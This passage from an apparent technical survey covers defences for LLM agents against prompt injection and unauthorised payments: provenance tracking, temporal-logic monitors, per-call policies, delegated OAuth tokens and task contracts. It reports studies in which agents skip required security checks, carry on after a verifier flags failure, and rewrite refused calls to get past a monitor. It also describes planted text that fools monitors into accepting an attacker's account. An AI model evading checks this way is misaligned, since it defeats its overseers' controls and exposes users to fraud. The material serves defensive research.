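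All these designs except FIDES's basic label tracking require a different kind of agent. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentArmor*, keep the ordinary loop and try to reconstruct where each value came from. Before each tool call, their system does the following:

1. It turns the trace into a graph of prompts, model outputs, tool calls and results.
2. It infers which earlier prompts and results influenced the proposed call and its arguments.
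3. It adds information from a registry about each tool and the data it uses.
4. It gives the parts of the graph security types, similar to labels, and checks that no forbidden flow occurs.

For the payment agent, the graph should connect the payee in `send_money` to the email that contained the account number. Wang and colleagues report that AgentArmor reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 3% while lowering utility by 1%. CaMeL and FIDES reduced utility much more, though the tests differ.

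Step 2 is the weak point because AgentArmor has to infer what influenced the model, and if it misses a connection, the later checks work on an incomplete graph. CaMeL's interpreter can track that `invoice.account` came from `email` because it carried out that step itself. Copied account numbers are easy to trace, but if an email leads the agent to choose one genuine supplier over another, there may be no copied text to trace. Since AgentArmor can miss this kind of influence, the 3% is a measured rate and not guaranteed.

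### Adoption

Google has published research code for CaMeL, and Microsoft has done so for FIDES. Foerster and colleagues and Nikolaou and colleagues have built on this code. All the results above come from benchmarks and constructed scenarios, not from products in daily use. OpenAI's Codex, as Bolin described it in 2026, does not separate planning from reading.

The drop in completed tasks is one likely obstacle to adoption. Another is that somebody has to write and maintain the policies, as CaMeL's designers acknowledge. Willison doubts that ordinary users can manage security policies at all, and hopes for good defaults and a clear interface.

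An agent with a narrow job may not need a planning model. If an agent only pays invoices, a programmer can write the plan once: read the invoice, find the supplier in the register, compare the amount with the approved record, and then pay or ask the user. A quarantined model would still read the invoices, but no model would decide which tool to call next.

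## Checking each action against the history of the run

A company whose agent does many kinds of work may not want to rebuild it around a fixed plan. It can keep the ordinary agent loop and put a monitor between the model and its tools. What the monitor can prevent depends on how much of the run it records.

### Rules about a single call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) defines a policy as a list of rules that allow or forbid calls to a named tool, with conditions on the arguments. The harness refuses any call that no rule allows. A rule for the payment agent might allow `send_money` only for transfers of up to €5,000 to one account.

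The model that writes this policy from the user's request can also propose changes as tool results arrive. Before a change takes effect, an SMT solver checks whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one did not. (An SMT solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once.) Someone must approve any change that adds permissions, but changes that only remove them take effect automatically. Even if an injected email fools the model, it cannot add a permission without approval.

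*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticised an earlier version of Progent because hostile tool results could lead it to relax its own policy. The solver check addresses that criticism as long as the approver is careful. Two other objections in the paper still apply. Progent does nothing about harmful text in the agent's answers, and its guarantees depend on complete and correct policies.

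On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and only 6% of policy changes needed approval. On ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Many of these attacks probably need a tool or an argument that the user's task doesn't need, and rules about single calls work well for catching such calls.

They are less useful when the task and the attack need the same tool. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay the invoice in the inbox, and the first policy allows a payment to any account. After reading the planted email, the model narrows the policy to allow payments only to the attacker's account. The solver accepts the new policy because it allows fewer calls, even though it now blocks payment to the real supplier.

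*AgentSpec* (2025) describes rules with a trigger, a condition and a response. When the agent proposes a financial transaction, for example, a rule can test whether the amount exceeds a limit and, if so, ask the user to confirm. Programmers can give such systems a memory by writing extra code for each application. Kekatos and colleagues argue that this code is hard to audit and reuse. They prefer to state the rule in a logic that an existing general-purpose monitor can evaluate.

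### The payee rule in temporal logic

Their language is metric first-order temporal logic. It can refer to every payee in a run, to the order of events and to the time between them. The rule "no transfer to a payee never seen in account data" becomes

□ ∀*p*. (transfer(*p*) → ⧫ known_payee(*p*))

Here □ means "at every point in the run", ∀*p* means "for every payee *p*", and ⧫ means "now or at some earlier point". The monitor raises an alarm at the first transfer to a payee that did not appear in any earlier account data. The monitor works as follows in the two payment runs.

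| Event | Legitimate run | Attacked run |
|---|---|---|
| `read_inbox` | No payee becomes known, because an email is not account data | The same |
| `get_transactions` | The supplier becomes a known payee | The same |
| `send_money` | The payee is the supplier, so the call passes | The payee is not known, so the call breaks the rule |

The monitor only has to store the set of known payees, so it does not need to reread the trace at each step.

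Kekatos and colleagues also wrote five generic rules. Each requires approval before one kind of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, making a payment, sending data out, or changing a setting or device.

### Results on recorded runs

They tested the rules by replaying AgentDojo's recorded GPT-4o runs offline through MonPoly, an existing monitor for this logic, and their own implementation.

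The generic rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) and 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). Because the recordings contain no approvals, every payment breaks the payment rule, and the monitor does little more than detect risky tools. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a keyword list would have given the same verdicts. On the banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs. The researchers recommend the rules for choosing runs to review, not for blocking calls.

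The payee rule uses the history and separates the runs better. A similar rule for office tasks flags emails to addresses that never appeared in a directory entry. Compared with a rule that flags all outgoing data, it reduced alarms on harmless runs from 15.2% to 10.9% and detection from 42.5% to 39.2%.

Dividing the detection rate by the false alarm rate shows how much an alarm should raise suspicion. For banking, the ratio was 1.80 for a rule that flags every transfer and a still low 2.92 for the payee rule (70.0% divided by 24.0%). If one run in 100 were a successful attack, only about 3% of the payee rule's alarms would be genuine. Because GPT-4o had only 25 harmless banking runs, the payee rule's true false alarm rate could plausibly lie between 11.5% and 43.4%.

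A monitor also has to recognise what each tool does, and mistakes in doing so are easy to miss. An early version of the test treated any tool with "ack" in its name as an acknowledgement, and therefore as an approval. This matched `invite_user_to_slack`, so inviting someone to Slack switched off every rule for the rest of the run. Correcting this and a related error raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1%.

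Running a second monitor would not have revealed the error. In a test on the attack chains from *STAC*, four monitors, one of them formally verified, flagged the same 347 of 483 chains. But all four read the same translated log, so a mistake in the translation would have affected them all.

Some harm leaves no pattern in the tool calls. R-Judge is a set of 571 agent records that people labelled safe or unsafe, and many of the unsafe ones involve bad advice or a breach of privacy in the text. The generic rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones.

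### History that an attacker can write

The first version of the payee rule counted an account as known if its number had appeared after the word "recipient" or "sender" anywhere in the earlier text. Kekatos and colleagues added one line in that format, naming the attacker's account, to each run that the rule had flagged. The rule then accepted the payment in 94.0% of the 403 banking runs. An equivalent line defeated the email rule in 99.0% of 203 runs. The line only has to work on the monitor, so a model that resists injection offers no protection against it.

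Accepting account numbers only from tool results would not help, because the planted line imitated a tool result. The improved rule, which the payment agent's policy already uses, ties each number to the lookup that returned it:

known(*p*) ↔ ⧫ (lookup(*t*) ∧ ○ result(*t*, *p*))

The symbol ○ means "at the next event". A payee *p* is known only if the agent issued a lookup *t* whose answer contained *p*. With this rule, the planted line never worked in either set of runs, and detection and false alarms did not change.

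This result covers only the tested attacks, in which the planted line was not the answer to any tool call. A real email reaches the agent as the answer to `read_inbox`, which the agent did call, so the monitor must not count that tool as a lookup. The monitor should also read only the account fields in the answer from `get_transactions`, because the sender of a payment writes its subject line and could put another account number there.

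On every run without an attacker, the two versions of the rule gave the same verdict. A buyer who tests a monitor only on ordinary work and known attacks could not tell the two versions apart.

### What a trace has to record

Kekatos and colleagues propose further conditions, such as approvals tied to one payee and amount, or contacts known before the session began, but could not test them because the recordings lack the necessary information. An audit of AgentDojo, *STAC* and R-Judge found no real timestamps, no structured record of what each action changed, and almost no approvals. For comparison, the researchers searched τ-bench, a customer service benchmark whose policies require the agent to ask before changing anything.

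| | AgentDojo | *STAC* | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| User messages per run | 1.00 | 2.61 | 7.08 |
| Runs in which the user gives permission before the risky action | 0% | 0.6% | 52.5% |

AgentDojo's simulated user sends only one message, at the start, so it cannot approve any of the agent's actions. Adding a field for approvals would not help unless the benchmark also let the user reply. τ-bench has multi-turn conversations with the user but no attacks, so it cannot be used to measure how well an approval rule detects attacks.

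The researchers propose that every event in a trace should have twelve fields. For the payment agent, they might hold the following.

| Field | Content for a payment |
|---|---|
| `timestamp` | The time of the call |
| `actor` | The agent that proposed it |
| `tool` | `send_money` |
| `action` | Payment |
| `object` | The invoice |
| `recipient` | The payee's account |
| `source` | The lookup that returned the account |
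| `approval_id` | The user's approval of this payee and amount |
| `session_id` | The run |
| `state_before`, `state_after` | The unpaid amount before and after |
| `trust_domain` | Who controls the source, such as the bank or an outsider |

The harness has all this information when it executes a call, so recording it adds little overhead. Timestamps would allow approvals to expire. In one of the researchers' examples, a user's consent to sending data out lasts 24 hours. MonPoly allowed the transfer after 12 hours and flagged the same transfer after 48. The researchers wrote these logs themselves, so the example shows that the language can express such a rule, but not how well it would work in practice. Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle, since MonPoly processed at least 52,000 events per second.

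### Checking a call while the model writes it

A monitor normally waits for a complete tool call. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe a system called Agent-C that can intervene earlier. A developer writes rules about the order of calls and the values in them. In its notation, a payment rule could look like this:

```
before(
  send_money(recipient=p, invoice=i), True,
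  f:get_supplier_account(invoice=i),
  output(f) == p && state(invoice_approved(i)) == true
)
```

Before the agent pays *p* for invoice *i*, it must have looked up the supplier's account for that invoice and received *p*. The `state` condition asks the accounting system for a fact that may not be in the trace. Agent-C applies the rule as follows:

1. It reads the part of the call that the model has written so far.
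2. It fetches any records that the rule mentions.
3. It turns the rule and the trace into a formula, and an SMT solver determines whether the call would break the rule.
4. If it would, Agent-C makes the model write something else and penalises the rejected choice.
5. It repeats this until the call complies or the number of attempts runs out.

Agent-C checks every call before execution. If a call fails, Agent-C can go back to a single argument when the model is open-weight. With a closed model, it has to request a new call because the provider does not reveal the probabilities of all possible tokens.

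Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on airline and retail tasks from τ-bench. Open-weight models followed the policies in 37.79% of cases without a guard, 82.27% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. With Agent-C, GPT-5's policy conformance rose from 83.7% to 100% and its share of completed tasks from 66.1% to 70.6%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, conformance rose from 77.4% to 100% and completed tasks from 71.8% to 75.2%.

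A correct checker that no call can bypass should reach 100% on its own rules. The rise in completed tasks is more informative, but the researchers count a task as completed only if the agent also followed the policy. An unguarded agent gets no credit for tasks it finished by breaking a rule, so the figures do not show how much more work the guarded agent got done.

In one test, a customer who had paid by card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. The system prompt forbade this, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 still tried to issue the refund. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a human. This protection depends on the shop having accurate payment records and a correctly written refund rule.

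### Rules that require a later action

A company may also want the agent to do something after a payment, such as report it to the user. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a system that handles such rules. Each of its contracts has an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee about the agent's behavior. If a payment goes wrong, an operator can then tell whether the agent broke its guarantee or an assumption failed, for example because the supplier register did not supply valid data.

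Two guarantees about reporting look similar but behave differently:

G(payment → F report)

G(payment → X report)

G means "always", F means "now or later in the run", and X means "at the agent's next action". The guarantee with F stays open until the run ends, because the report may still come. ContrAgent reminds the agent of any open obligations at the end and records a failure if the report is still missing, but by then the payment has gone through. The guarantee with X is stricter, and the monitor can enforce it by refusing any action except writing the report after a payment. It cannot make the model write the report, though, so the run may stop there.

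ContrAgent can also keep the running totals needed to catch a payment split into instalments.

Xiao and colleagues tested the system with a Gemini 2.5 Flash agent on SOPBench, which covers seven kinds of customer service. The tasks include both requests that the written procedure permits and requests that it forbids.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
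|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The prompt and the second model made the agent refuse much legitimate work, while ContrAgent refused almost none. With a weaker model, the safety score fell to 45% using the prompt but stayed at 98% using ContrAgent. However, SOPBench supplies its procedures in a structured form, which is much easier to turn into contracts than a company handbook.

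Xiao and colleagues also replayed AgentDojo's recorded GPT-4o runs. Their contracts blocked actions whose target came from a tool result, unless the user had named that target or it was on a list of legitimate ones. This reduced the attack success rate from 47.7% to 11.1%, with one fewer task completed. The list came partly from the benchmark's own record of what each task should change, which a company would not have in advance. Contracts learned from the recorded attacks reduced the rate to 0.79%, but they were tested on the same attacks, and the researchers present this figure only as a diagnostic.

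### What the agent does after a refusal

Replays stop at the first refusal, but a live agent keeps going. Suppose the monitor refuses a payment to a new supplier whose account is not in the register. An agent that can edit the register may add the account and try again, and the second payment satisfies the rule. Requiring an entry to be at least 30 days old, as the hand-worked rule did, would prevent this.

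Dantas and colleagues report a τ-bench study in which a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The survey calls this the "verifier tax" and notes that the finding needs independent replication.

Agents can also abandon a protection when nobody has refused anything. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) caused failures in protective services such as a scanner that has to check a file before an upload. An attacker could cause such a failure without sending the model any text, for example by using up a request quota that the victim shares. The researchers tested seven models on file, upload and database tasks. In 41 of 249 runs with a targeted failure, the agent carried on without the protection, compared with 9 of 247 runs with random failures.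 It still completed the task in 39 of these 50 runs, so a test of task success would not reveal the problem. The agents also skipped protections in 84 of 251 runs in which nothing failed.

In a second set of tests, agents continued without protection in 68 runs even though a verification tool had correctly reported to them that the check had failed.

Ma and colleagues then built ARGUS, which keeps the requirements outside the agent's plan. An upload needs proof that a scan of that exact file succeeded, whichever scanner the agent uses. Changing the file later invalidates the proof. The agent can submit an alternative plan, which ARGUS tries on copies of the data. ARGUS checks the requirements again just before each real action, because a permission may have expired in the meantime.

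In a further 864 runs, all 97 losses of protection occurred without a defence. ARGUS prevented such losses both when it only blocked calls and when it also helped the agent recover, but agents safely completed more tasks with the help. When services failed, GPT-4o mini safely completed 9 of 35 tasks with blocking alone and 21 of 33 with help. DeepSeek Flash completed 28 of 36 and 35 of 35, while Qwen Plus gained less. ARGUS accepted only 23 alternative plans, so most of the benefit probably came from telling the agent what was missing and how to supply it. The protection covers only actions that pass through ARGUS.

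He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, prepare the alternative before the agent starts. Their system works in four steps:

1. A language model translates the policy into formal rules, and a person checks them.
2. The planner writes a plan with branches, using tested sub-plans for standard procedures such as a refund.
3. Dafny, a program verifier, checks that every call meets its tool's conditions, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path through it follows the policy. If a check fails, the planner tries again, up to eight times.
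4. During the run, a monitor checks every call against the same rules. After a refusal, the agent sees which steps of the plan remain open to it.

For the payment agent, the plan could have one branch for accounts in the register and another that asks the user. If the model tries to pay an account that isn't in the register, the monitor blocks the payment and the model must ask the user under the plan. This design suits rules about later actions, because Dafny can check before the run that every path through the plan includes the required report.

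The table shows the share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 completed without breaking a rule, and the cost per task. Toolathlon consists of long tasks with files and documents.

| Tasks | No guard | Best other guard | SOTERIA | Cost, no guard | Cost, SOTERIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% | $0.318 | $0.796 |
| Retail | 46.5% | 38.6% | 90.4% | $0.370 | $0.640 |
| Toolathlon | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% | $0.972 | $0.431 |

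SOTERIA recorded no violations on any of the 207 tasks with any of four models. This again follows from checking every call against the rules that define a violation. He and colleagues also corrected and added rules while auditing the results, so the rules may suit these tasks better than new ones. On Toolathlon, the unguarded agent finished 30.2% of tasks, including those where it violated rules, compared with 18.6% for SOTERIA.

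On the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, 20% of runs had a violation when the agent used a verified plan with sub-plans but no monitor, because the model did not always follow the plan. Adding the monitor removed these violations and raised the share of tasks completed without a violation from 50% to 60%.

### Approvals and origins across operations

An agent may also respond to a refusal by rewriting the call. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports this behaviour with a monitor that checks who authorised each action and where its data came from.

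AGATE checks whether an action is authorised against a ledger of approvals. Each approval applies to one tool with exactly the approved arguments. By default, it expires after 30 minutes or three uses. AGATE uses a separate ledger to detect repeated requests, so a second payment to the same account would need a new approval even if the old one had uses left. A claim in an email or memory file that the user has approved something never enters the approval ledger.

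For the question about data, AGATE stores fingerprints of short passages from the files and web pages that the agent reads, and compares them with the text of later calls that leave the protected area. In one of its scenarios, instructions tell the agent to copy a "deployment check" value, which is really a password, from a file into a public internet address record. Reading the file and updating the record are both routine, but the fingerprint links the text in the update to the file.

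The experiments used harmless stand-ins for business tools. In one scenario, AGATE refused a request to delete a mailbox because the request's arguments matched untrusted text. The agent then changed the arguments, and AGATE allowed the next request. AGATE also refused at least one call in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, because legitimate work also copies text from files.

An attacker can evade a rule that blocks suspicious values by changing a value's form. The payee rule accepts only values from a trusted lookup, so the monitor refuses a rewritten account number. The payee rule is therefore safer for payments, but it would be of little use for an email body, where almost any text can be legitimate.

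AGATE also depends on the harness it runs in. It could refuse calls in DeepSeek Harness, but in the tested version of OpenCode it could only record them.

### Estimating risk from earlier runs

All these monitors wait until a call breaks a written rule. *ProbGuard* (2025) estimates the danger earlier. It sorts the situations in recorded runs into a limited number of states and learns how often each state leads to each other state. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present one. The risk *r* in a state *s* is then

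*r*(*s*) = Σ *P*(*s*, *s*′) *r*(*s*′)

The sum covers all possible next states *s*′, and *P*(*s*, *s*′) is the learned probability of moving from *s* to *s*′. Unsafe states have a risk of 1, and states that cannot lead to an unsafe state have a risk of 0. The monitor intervenes when the risk exceeds a chosen threshold.

ProbGuard was designed for uncertain environments and tested on household robots and self-driving vehicles. It added less than 50 milliseconds of delay for the robots and about 100 for the vehicles. A statistical bound limits how far the learned probabilities are likely to be from the true ones, given the number of recorded runs. Developers also use other learned monitors that score sequences of actions.

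For the payment agent, such an estimate could trigger a question to the user before the agent proposes a transfer. But the bound assumes that future runs resemble the recorded ones, and an attacker can look for a sequence of actions that rarely led to harm in the past. The payee check is therefore still needed when the estimated risk is low.

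## Passing identity and permission between agents and tools

A task can pass through several agents before it is carried out. For example, a user might ask a general assistant to pay a €3,000 invoice. The assistant delegates the job to an accounts agent that serves the whole company, and the accounts agent calls the bank's payment tool through MCP. The two agents communicate through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that agents use to find each other and delegate tasks. Lotfi, Karim and colleagues point out that A2A lets each agent identify only its immediate caller.

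| Receiver | Whom it can identify | What it cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant | The user, who has logged in | – |
| The accounts agent | The assistant | Which user asked |
| The bank's tool | The accounts agent | Whether a user or another agent was involved at all |

The bank would receive the same request if it came from an intern with no right to make payments, or from an outsider who had taken over the assistant. The bank accepts the order because the accounts agent is allowed to pay. The assistant could pass on the user's credentials instead, but then any agent in the chain could keep and reuse them.

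### Three standards on one chain

OAuth is a family of standards in which an authorization server issues tokens, which are short-lived credentials that a program sends with its requests. With three OAuth extensions, the accounts agent's token for the bank could look like this:

```json
{
  "sub": "the user",
  "act": { "sub": "accounts agent", "act": { "sub": "assistant" } },
  "aud": "the bank's payment tool",
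  "scope": "payments",
  "cnf": { "jkt": "hash of the accounts agent's public key" }
}
```

Token exchange (RFC 8693) provides the `act` field, which records who is acting for whom. The accounts agent sends the authorization server the token it got from the assistant and receives a new one for the bank. The bank can now refuse the intern's payment, because the token names the intern as the user. Under the standard, the bank decides based on the user and the accounts agent, and earlier agents in the chain don't affect the decision because they are listed only for information.

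Audience restriction (RFC 8707) limits where a token works. The accounts agent names the service it wants to call, and the authorization server writes that service into the token's `aud` claim. If the agent also uses a currency converter, the converter's operator receives a token that the bank will reject.

DPoP (RFC 9449) limits who can use a token. The accounts agent holds a private key and signs a short proof for each request, and the bank checks the proof against the hash in `cnf`. A thief who copies the token from a log cannot use it without the key.

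These measures don't help if an attacker controls the accounts agent itself, because that agent has both the token and the key. Lotfi and colleagues mainly criticize the agent protocols for leaving such protections optional, so an agent cannot rely on the others in its chain to use them.

### What A2A and MCP require

The A2A protocol reached version 1.0 in March 2026. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that describes the agent and how to reach it. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists the card's required and optional fields, and Google Cloud's reference adds a rule about HTTPS. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a post from the gateway vendor API7, explains how servers handle callers.

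| Subject | Rule in A2A |
|---|---|
| The agent's address | Required, with HTTPS in production |
| A list of skills | Required |
| A list of accepted login methods | Optional |
| A signature on the card | Optional |
| Authenticating callers | The server must do it |
| Deciding what a caller may do | Left to the server |
| The user's identity | Not part of the message |

MCP's November 2025 edition makes authorization optional. If a server uses it, clients must name that server when they request a token, and the server must reject tokens issued for any other service. These rules protect the last hop to the bank, but they don't identify the user who started the chain.

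A signature on an Agent Card shows who signed it and that nobody has changed it since, but, like a signature on a tool definition, it does not show that the agent is safe. The skills listed on the card are the agent's own claims, and Lotfi and colleagues note that A2A has no procedure for testing them. A hostile agent could list invoice payment as a skill, receive a company's supplier data with the task, and return a false confirmation of payment.

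A2A groups related messages under a context identifier, but the context has no owner. According to Lotfi and colleagues, any authenticated client that obtains a valid identifier can read the conversation so far or add to it. In the payment chain, another client could add a message that gives a false new account for the supplier. The accounts agent's developer can prevent this by recording which user and client opened each context and denying access to everyone else.

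### Different permissions for different agents

Even a well-protected token with the scope "payments" allows any payment until it expires. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes what an agent is able to do from what it is permitted to do. For example, a research agent might be able to write a valid order to a broker even though its user has never allowed it to place one.

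Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, build this distinction into CapScope, a system for coding agents that delegate work to each other:

1. Before any agent opens a file, a model reads the user's request and the project's file names and proposes permissions for the task. Ordinary code turns them into a fixed ceiling.
2. An agent that delegates work also requests permissions for the new agent. The harness grants only those that lie within the ceiling.
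3. The harness checks every call against the permissions of the agent that made it.

If *D* is the ceiling and *C*′ the set of requested permissions, the new agent receives

*C*″ = { *c*′ ∈ *C*′ | *c*′ ⪯ *c* for some *c* ∈ *D* }

Here *c*′ ⪯ *c* means that *c*′ allows the same kind of action as *c*, with no wider scope.

In the CapScope example, one agent runs a project's tests and another repairs the code. The test output contains a planted instruction to change a signing key. The key is in an ordinary source file, and the task requires permission to edit source files, so a single policy for the whole task would allow the change. CapScope blocks it because the agent that runs the tests has no permission to write.

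The researchers tested five small Python repairs with instructions planted in five kinds of text, which gave 75 runs for each method.

| Method | Attack carried out | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| A fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy for each task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

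The model still proposed the injected action in 34 of the CapScope runs, so most of the protection came from refusing calls. The agent often retried after a refusal, which explains part of the extra time. All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md, an instruction file that the harness loads automatically. Bouras and colleagues explain that a permission can be broader than its subtask needs, and that injected text can influence which permissions an agent requests for another. They used only one model, and larger projects may need permissions that are harder to predict.

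In the payment chain, the agent that reads invoices would have no permission to pay. But it could still pass the attacker's account number to the agent that can pay, so the payee check remains necessary.

Adding agents does not automatically divide authority between them. *AuthorityLens* (2026) distinguishes replicating authority, where each agent can act alone, from separating it, where several must act together. For example, an attacker can target either of two agents if each can call the payment tool alone, but must compromise both if one prepares payments and the other has to approve them.

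CapScope stores its permissions in the harness. *AgentCap* (2026) instead issues signed permissions, which a gateway in front of the MCP tools validates before forwarding each call. Each permission belongs to one agent and one session, with limits on the action, resource, purpose, lifetime and budget. A delegated permission cannot allow more than the permission it came from. With GPT-5.4, no attack succeeded on AgentDojo or on InjecAgent, another benchmark of prompt injections. The transfer records that Shah and Kathrotia propose also cover delegation, so ordinary code can check whether an action exceeds what the delegating agent was allowed to do.

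### Permissions for resources and for combinations of tools

A rule about the `send_money` tool does not apply when an agent pays through the bank's website. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) therefore attaches permissions to resources, whichever route the agent takes to them. A permission might allow the agent to read the calendar for June 2026. When the agent makes a call, a function from the calendar's developer works out which resources the call needs. AC4A allows the call only if the user's permissions, taken together, cover all of those resources. In a browser, it hides the parts of the page that the agent may not use.

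In one case study, an agent with permission to read June in the user's calendar could not read July or add an event in June. It could search for flights, but it needed further permissions to book one and to read the user's credit card. These cases show that the design works on real sites such as Outlook and Expedia, but Sharma and Grossman did not measure how often attacks succeeded.

AC4A has two weaknesses for payments. It cannot easily express a limit such as "checkout only below $200", and its permissions last until the user removes them, so permission to change one meeting could later let the agent delete another on the same day. *Agent libOS* (2026) handles one-time approvals with a separate, single-use permission. Someone also has to keep AC4A's map of each website up to date, because page elements missing from the map stay visible to the agent.

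For combinations of tools, the strictest-policy rule of Schneider and colleagues amounts to a short calculation. If tool *i* handles data up to sensitivity *C*ᵢ, may run in the network zones *Z*ᵢ and allows sessions of length *τ*ᵢ, the session gets

*C* = max *C*ᵢ,  *Z* = ⋂ *Z*ᵢ,  *τ* = min *τ*ᵢ

Adding a tool can therefore only tighten the policy. The system also raises the session's sensitivity when the agent opens more sensitive data than expected. In one scenario, an agent reads public documents and then salary records, and the system ends the session when the agent tries to upload something to an outside service. The researchers demonstrated this part on only three scenarios.

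In the stricter mode, 91 of the 95 rejected policy pairs failed only because their sensitivity levels differed. The email policy was incompatible with every other policy in the catalogue. A company would have to classify its tools carefully to avoid blocking ordinary work, and it still could not tell from the classification whether a particular payment belongs to the user's task.

### A contract for one task

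Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGrant*, tie permission to the task itself. Before the agent reads any outside text, a model turns the user's request into a contract with four parts, and ordinary code checks it for gaps and contradictions. For the invoice, the contract might be:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| MAY | One call to `send_money` |
| MUST | Read the invoice, look up the supplier, then pay |
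| BIND | The payee comes from the supplier register and the amount from the invoice |
| VERIFY | The bank reports success for this payee and amount |

Tool results can fill in the payee and amount, but they cannot add another payment. When the agent proposes a payment, TraceGrant checks that the contract allows it, that the earlier steps are complete, and that the evidence supports each important value. It then issues a single-use certificate for that exact call. After the call, it checks what happened against the certificate, and it accepts the task as finished only after every required step has succeeded.

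Liao and colleagues compared TraceGrant with other defences, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent's model.

| Defence | AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | AgentDojo attack success rate | ASB attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.28% | 9.64% | 85.00% |
| Progent | 73.62% | 1.52% | 4.00% |
| CaMeL | 75.30% | 1.48% | 19.00% |
| FIDES | 56.91% | 0.42% | – |
| TraceGrant | 80.71% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

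TraceGrant took 32% longer per task than an undefended agent on AgentDojo and 41% longer on ASB. Its attack success rate of zero on AgentDojo is weak evidence that its runtime checks work, because the rate was only 0.76% with those checks off. A better test sent 82 forbidden calls directly to the checks. TraceGrant refused all of them, compared with 11.4% when the checks were off.

### A valid certificate for the wrong payment

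Liao and colleagues also attacked TraceGrant on 100 high-risk tasks, using full knowledge of its design and of each contract. Two attacks (2%) succeeded, and both sent money to the attacker's account. In 47 of the other 98 cases, the run never reached a high-risk call, so the 2% does not measure how often an attack gets past the checks once it reaches them.

In one attack, the attacker replaced the account number and amount in the file for a bill that the user had asked the agent to pay. The two attacks that succeeded against Randori took the same route. The contract named this file as the source, so TraceGrant issued a valid certificate and later correctly confirmed that the agent had paid the account on it.

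In the other, the user asked the agent to adjust a rent payment after reading the landlord's notices. The contract required evidence for the amount and the choice of payment to change, but not for the payee, which was an optional argument of that tool. A poisoned notice changed the payee too. The researchers had earlier compared 97 contracts with handwritten versions and found none that allowed too much, so the handwritten version for this task had presumably missed the payee as well.

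OAuth tokens have the same limit. Either of these payments could reach the bank with a token that has the correct user, agents, audience and key. The token shows that the user allowed the agent to make payments, but not that the user wanted to pay this account. The token also stays valid if a summary drops the user's instruction never to pay new suppliers. The harness still needs evidence from a source the attacker cannot write to, or the user's confirmation of the payee and amount.

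### Mandatory rules and their cost

Lotfi and colleagues' case for mandatory protections is strong for delegation, because one agent that lacks them can break the delegation chain. If the accounts agent skips the token exchange, the bank cannot identify the user, even if the assistant's developer followed the standards carefully.

*Agent Control Protocol* (2026), a specification for agents that work between companies, requires every action to have a valid identity, permission and delegation chain, and an acceptable level of risk. If any part of the control system fails, the protocol denies the action, so an outage could stop every payment, including urgent ones.

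Mandatory rules would also exclude agents that cannot yet exchange tokens or sign proofs. More than 150 organisations have adopted A2A, and its short list of requirements has probably helped. Older software also makes changes harder, because a request without a version header counts as A2A 0.3, according to an article from the Agentic AI Foundation. A server that enforces newer rules must either refuse such requests or continue to support the old rules.

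It seems reasonable to make the rules mandatory for actions that can do serious harm and leave them optional elsewhere. A bank can refuse any payment request whose token does not identify the user, name the bank as its audience and contain the caller's key, without waiting for A2A to change. An agent that only reports the weather could continue without such tokens. But the bank cannot add the user's identity if an earlier agent left it out, so banks and agent developers would have to agree on what every agent in a payment chain must pass on.

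## Keeping records that an outsider can verify

Suppose the bank pays €3,000 to a thief on an order with a valid token. The supplier still wants its money, and the company, the bank and the accounts agent's developer may each blame one of the others. An investigator has to answer four questions, ideally from records that none of those parties could have altered afterwards.

| Question | Record that could answer it |
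|---|---|
| Which text did the agent read? | A hash of the email and of every other text that entered the context |
| Where did the account number come from? | A link from the payee to the tool result that contained it |
| Which rule allowed the call? | The monitor's decision and the version of the policy |
| Who approved what? | The approver's identity, with the exact payee and amount |

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes eight fields for each record: the call the model proposed, the rules that evaluated it, any human approval, the call the harness executed, its effects, the texts that led to the call, the versions of the code, and the agent that delegated the task. The record also includes the wording of the approval request, which Kekatos and colleagues' twelve-field trace does not. If the user approved the payment, the investigator can check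 whether the request showed the account number.

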